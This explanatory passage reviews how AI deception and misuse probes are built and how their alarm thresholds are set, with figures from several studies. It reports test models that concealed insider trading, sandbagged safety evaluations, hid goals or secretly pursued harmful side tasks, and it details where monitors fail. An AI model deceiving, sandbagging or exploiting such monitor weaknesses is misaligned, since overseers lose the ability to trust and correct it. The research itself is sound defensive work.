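Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoder for Mythos Preview on a snapshot from post-training. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) audits image generators from which developers have tried to remove a concept. It trains its autoencoder only on the original model, so that the edit can't influence the features used to evaluate it. This suits a search for remnants of something the original model had learned. It would suit a search for new behaviors less well, because the autoencoder has had no chance to learn features for them.

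### Another developer's model as the reference

When no earlier version is available, an auditor can compare a model with an unrelated one. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using equal amounts of web and chat text. Their crosscoder reserves a separate group of features for each model. It found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers about China.

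In artificial data with known differences, this design found more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms, some of which were concepts that both models shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm. The share of features in each group doesn't show how different the models are, because the researchers set it before training, at 5% in the main comparison.

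The reference model also affects which opinions stand out. Llama's feature for American exceptionalism might have counted as shared if the other model had come from another American company. Any bias that Llama and Qwen both picked up from similar web text would be among the shared features, which an auditor looking for differences has no reason to examine.

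## Setting the alarm threshold of a deception probe

Comparing two models can reveal a change that nobody expected. An auditor who already knows what to look for, such as lying, can instead collect labelled examples and train a probe. The most common kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations a₁, a₂ and so on in one layer:

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until examples of the behaviour score high and the other examples score low. Probes add little compute because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

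Like an anomaly score, a probe's score needs a threshold. Researchers usually set it by running the probe on ordinary data in which deception should be absent. With 1,000 ordinary chats, they might put the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Ten chats reach it, so the false-positive rate on this sample is 1%. On new chats of the same kind, the rate will typically be between about 0.7% and 1.3%, because the threshold depends on only a few extreme chats.

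### A probe for lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used this procedure in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training examples as pairs with the same factual statement but different instructions. One instruction was "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other asked the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers supplied the statements themselves and left out the activations at the last five tokens of each. The probe was therefore trained on activations from "The blue whale is the…" but not from the word that makes the statement true or false, so it had to learn how the instruction changes the activations.

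The tests were more realistic. In some, a model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation or lied while playing a role. The AUROCs were above 0.96. The researchers set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1% on responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions unrelated to the tests. At that threshold, the probe caught 96% of the deceptive responses in the role-playing test.

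In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled across all the Alpaca responses. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the response averages, the probe caught only 73.2%.

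The corrected threshold must be higher than the original, so the original flagged more than 1% of the Alpaca responses. Short responses could cause this error. Suppose 970 responses have 500 tokens each and average scores near 0, with 1% of their tokens scoring above 1. Another 30 responses have 10 tokens each, all with a score of 5. The short responses supply only 300 of the 485,300 tokens, so the pooled threshold is still about 1. All 30 short responses exceed it, so the false-positive rate is 3%.

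Some of the probe's false alarms were on completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues report that later work found that probes of this kind also often flag fiction and harmless role-play. These probes may partly be detecting a difference between recalling facts and making things up. All the honest training examples were plain statements of fact, so the probe did not have to learn to distinguish lies from fiction.

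### The honest examples and the ordinary chats

A deception probe depends on two baselines: honest training examples, which help determine what the score measures, and ordinary chats (here, Alpaca responses), which set how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Replacing the Alpaca responses with other chats would move the threshold but not change the AUROC, while replacing the training instructions can change both.

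Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the pair of instructions explained 71.0%.

One of their test sets contains false answers that a model gives under pressure even though it has learned the facts. With the original pair of instructions, the probe's AUROC on this set was 0.374, which is worse than chance. A pair about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. Over all ten test sets, the original pair averaged 0.689 and the best single pair 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the test results. Their experiments with artificial data suggest that users could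 get similar gains if they knew in advance which kind of deception to expect.

The threshold can fail even when the AUROC is still well above chance. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and then asked them about it directly. The Apollo probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.75 on these models. Its balanced accuracy at the Alpaca threshold fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The misplaced threshold therefore probably lost much of the remaining signal.

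Cooney and colleagues also tested a probe on the model's answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" It had the same AUROC of 0.75 but a higher balanced accuracy of 0.65. They had set its threshold on Alpaca responses followed by the same question. This may have helped, because the activations then come from a yes-or-no answer in both the Alpaca chats and the tests.

### A million conversations

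Even a well-placed threshold produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, of which 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. A false-positive rate of 1% on the other 999,900 produces 9,999 false alarms, so only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. If the company chose the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chats, but the rate on its real traffic is 3%, the share of correct alarms falls to about 0.3%.

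| False-positive rate on real traffic | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 29,997 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 48.7% |

A probe can still be useful when only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. Reviewers would find 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations by reading about 10,000 conversations instead of a million. But small errors in the false alarm rate matter when people have to read every alarm. In an email filtering example in *ConformalGuard* (2026), a false alarm rate of 1.5% instead of 1% raises the number of legitimate emails that analysts must check each day from 500 to 750.

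The last two rows of the table are optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer deceptive conversations. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification on records of AI agents at work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, and a third as many (18.9%) at 1%.

Those false-positive rates are also per turn, while the detection rates are per run. If each turn of a harmless run independently has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, a 50-turn run has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one. The table above would need the false-positive rate per conversation.

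### Long prompts and harmless talk about hacking

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how much false-positive rates can change when the text changes. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes detect misuse by people rather than deception by the model, but setting the threshold raises the same problem. The researchers set the threshold on short prompts and then tested the probes on other kinds of text.

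| Test | Linear probe, average over all tokens | Linear probe, highest running average | Probe chosen for further tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% |
| Very long coding prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% |
| Long harmless security conversations flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% |
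| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% |

The long coding prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average. The probe in the middle column keeps a running average that gives most weight to the latest few tokens, and scores the text by the highest value this average reaches. A long prompt has many more chances to produce a high value by accident. Averaging over all the tokens avoids this but hides short attacks. If 100 attack tokens each score 10 and the other 900,000 tokens score 0, the average is about 0.001.

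The chosen probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, using weights learned in training, and takes the highest average. It had few false alarms on long code and missed few long attacks, although the researchers trained it only on shorter text. But it flagged about one in nine harmless conversations about security, compared with fewer than one in a hundred short coding prompts. A company with many customers in computer security would see far more false alarms than expected from the rate on ordinary coding.

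Unlike the Swahili conversations that set off the distance-based detector, harmless security questions resemble the attacks that the probe was trained to detect. Adding more ordinary chats to the threshold data would therefore not help much unless some were about security.

### Agent work and follow-up questions

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained deception probes on 163,016 varied transcripts and tested them on AI agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. After each action an agent took, their program inserted a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" It then scored the activations twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores.

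Subtracting one score from the other gives each transcript its own reference. If a transcript's length and unusualness add 4 to both scores, the extra 4 could cause a false alarm with a fixed threshold on one score, but it cancels in the difference. In one collection of agent tasks, however, long transcripts still caused false alarms with vaguer questions, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. The researchers therefore used the more specific question there, which an operator can ask only if they already know what misbehaviour they suspect.

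The researchers also tested two models that deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so its denial is a lie and the other's is true. A probe whose threshold was set using data similar to its training data caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

This is much better than Cooney and colleagues' results with models trained to hide something. But Hollinsworth and colleagues changed several things at once. They used far more varied training data, and instead of a linear probe they used a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens.

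### How companies set thresholds on live systems

Google DeepMind's results informed the probes that now monitor Gemini for misuse. In the published experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the short prompts, rather than aiming for a fixed false-positive rate. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

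They also tried using the probe alone for clear cases and sending cases with intermediate scores to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they sent on about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty was large.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several Anthropic systems that block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic set the thresholds of two early systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target in this case, but one was almost twice the other.

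Those two systems used language models as classifiers. The latest system uses a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every conversation and passes suspicious cases to a separate language model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the language model's, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of cases, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For a million conversations, that is 55,000 cases sent to the language model and 500 refusals, some of which may be justified. With two stages, the first threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks without inconveniencing many users.

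In an earlier two-stage version, Anthropic set the first threshold using known attacks instead of ordinary chats, so that it flagged the vast majority of those attacks. About 10% of real traffic then went to the second stage. Anthropic also found that detectors with the same refusal rate on ordinary chats can have different rates elsewhere. When it set both a probe and its separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

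### Resetting the threshold after an update

An update to the model can effectively raise or lower a probe's alarm threshold. When Shire and Kim kept a probe for harmful prompts fixed while moving from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the false-positive rate fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who watched only for a rise in alarms would not have noticed that the probe was catching fewer harmful prompts.

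The remedy is to keep the ordinary prompts that set the original threshold, run them through the updated model, and pick a new threshold from their scores. In nine comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. The new threshold restores the rate for prompts like the stored ones, but may not for others. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting the threshold worked only when the prompts came from the population used to validate it.

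They also tested a quick check that needs only the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is only (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated false-positive rate rises to about 6.4%. In one set of tests, across many layers, the check caught about 92% of the cases in which the rate at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught only 2% of the cases with such a change.

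### Floors and ceilings for probe scores

A threshold turns one case's score into an alarm. Researchers also need a reference for the performance score of the probe as a whole, for example to judge whether a model represents lying at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two. The floor is the performance achievable from some simple part of the input, such as the frequencies of short strings of letters. The ceiling is the best performance achievable from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's result becomes

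share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg mostly uses R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe's predictions explain. An R² of 0.6 can then mean quite different things:

| Floor | Ceiling | Share of headroom for a score of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 1 | −14% |

In the last row, the simple information predicts the answer better than the probe does, so the probe's score is not evidence that the model computes anything beyond that information.

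Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of simulated scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a model has to infer how much the true effect varies between studies. The floor used only each study's stated precision, and the ceiling also used the studies' results. On a new kind of data, the score of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about the right weights, not because the model's representation had got worse. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe's share of the headroom went from 78% to 82%.

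In that experiment, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. For published probes of language models, Garg had to estimate the floor and usually set the ceiling to 1. Setting the ceiling to 1 can make the share of headroom too low but not too high. One of these studies probed for whether a statement is true. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a classifier that used only short strings of letters and words was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe's success on those statements shows little about the model. When Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy fell to 49%. The probes reached 97% on the same test, or 94% of the headroom.

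The information used for the floor can also change the conclusion. Researchers have probed a model trained on the board game Othello for the colour of the disc on each square. The model sees only the moves, and discs change colour during play. Garg's floor used which player had placed each disc but ignored later colour changes, and was 80% accurate. The original linear probe scored 74%, which was well above chance (46%) but below the floor. But when the probe classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, it reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. The model apparently tracks the colour changes, but relative to the player whose turn it is.

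For probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or social status from a model's activations, a classifier given only the text set a floor of 92% to 98%, about as high as the probes' scores. The floor fell to between 76% and 90% when the text classifier was trained on another model's conversations. Garg recommends stating what information the floor and ceiling are based on before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several floors when there is no obvious choice.

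The same formula applies to the AUROCs of the deception probes. In one set of agent tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe reached 0.987, while the best language model that read only the agent's visible actions reached 0.977. The probe therefore covers 97% of the range from chance (0.5) to a perfect score (1), but 43% of the range from the language model's score to a perfect score. A monitor that also read the agent's private reasoning might set an even higher baseline.

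In the test with two models that deny the same goal, the transcripts have the same structure, so the text gives almost no clue about which denials are honest, and 0.5 is a reasonable baseline AUROC. The probe's AUROC of 0.995 closes 99% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. This is strong evidence that the activations contain information the text lacks, but the probe still flagged 3% of the honest denials. If it flagged ordinary conversations at that rate, only about 0.3% of its alarms in the example with a million conversations would be correct.
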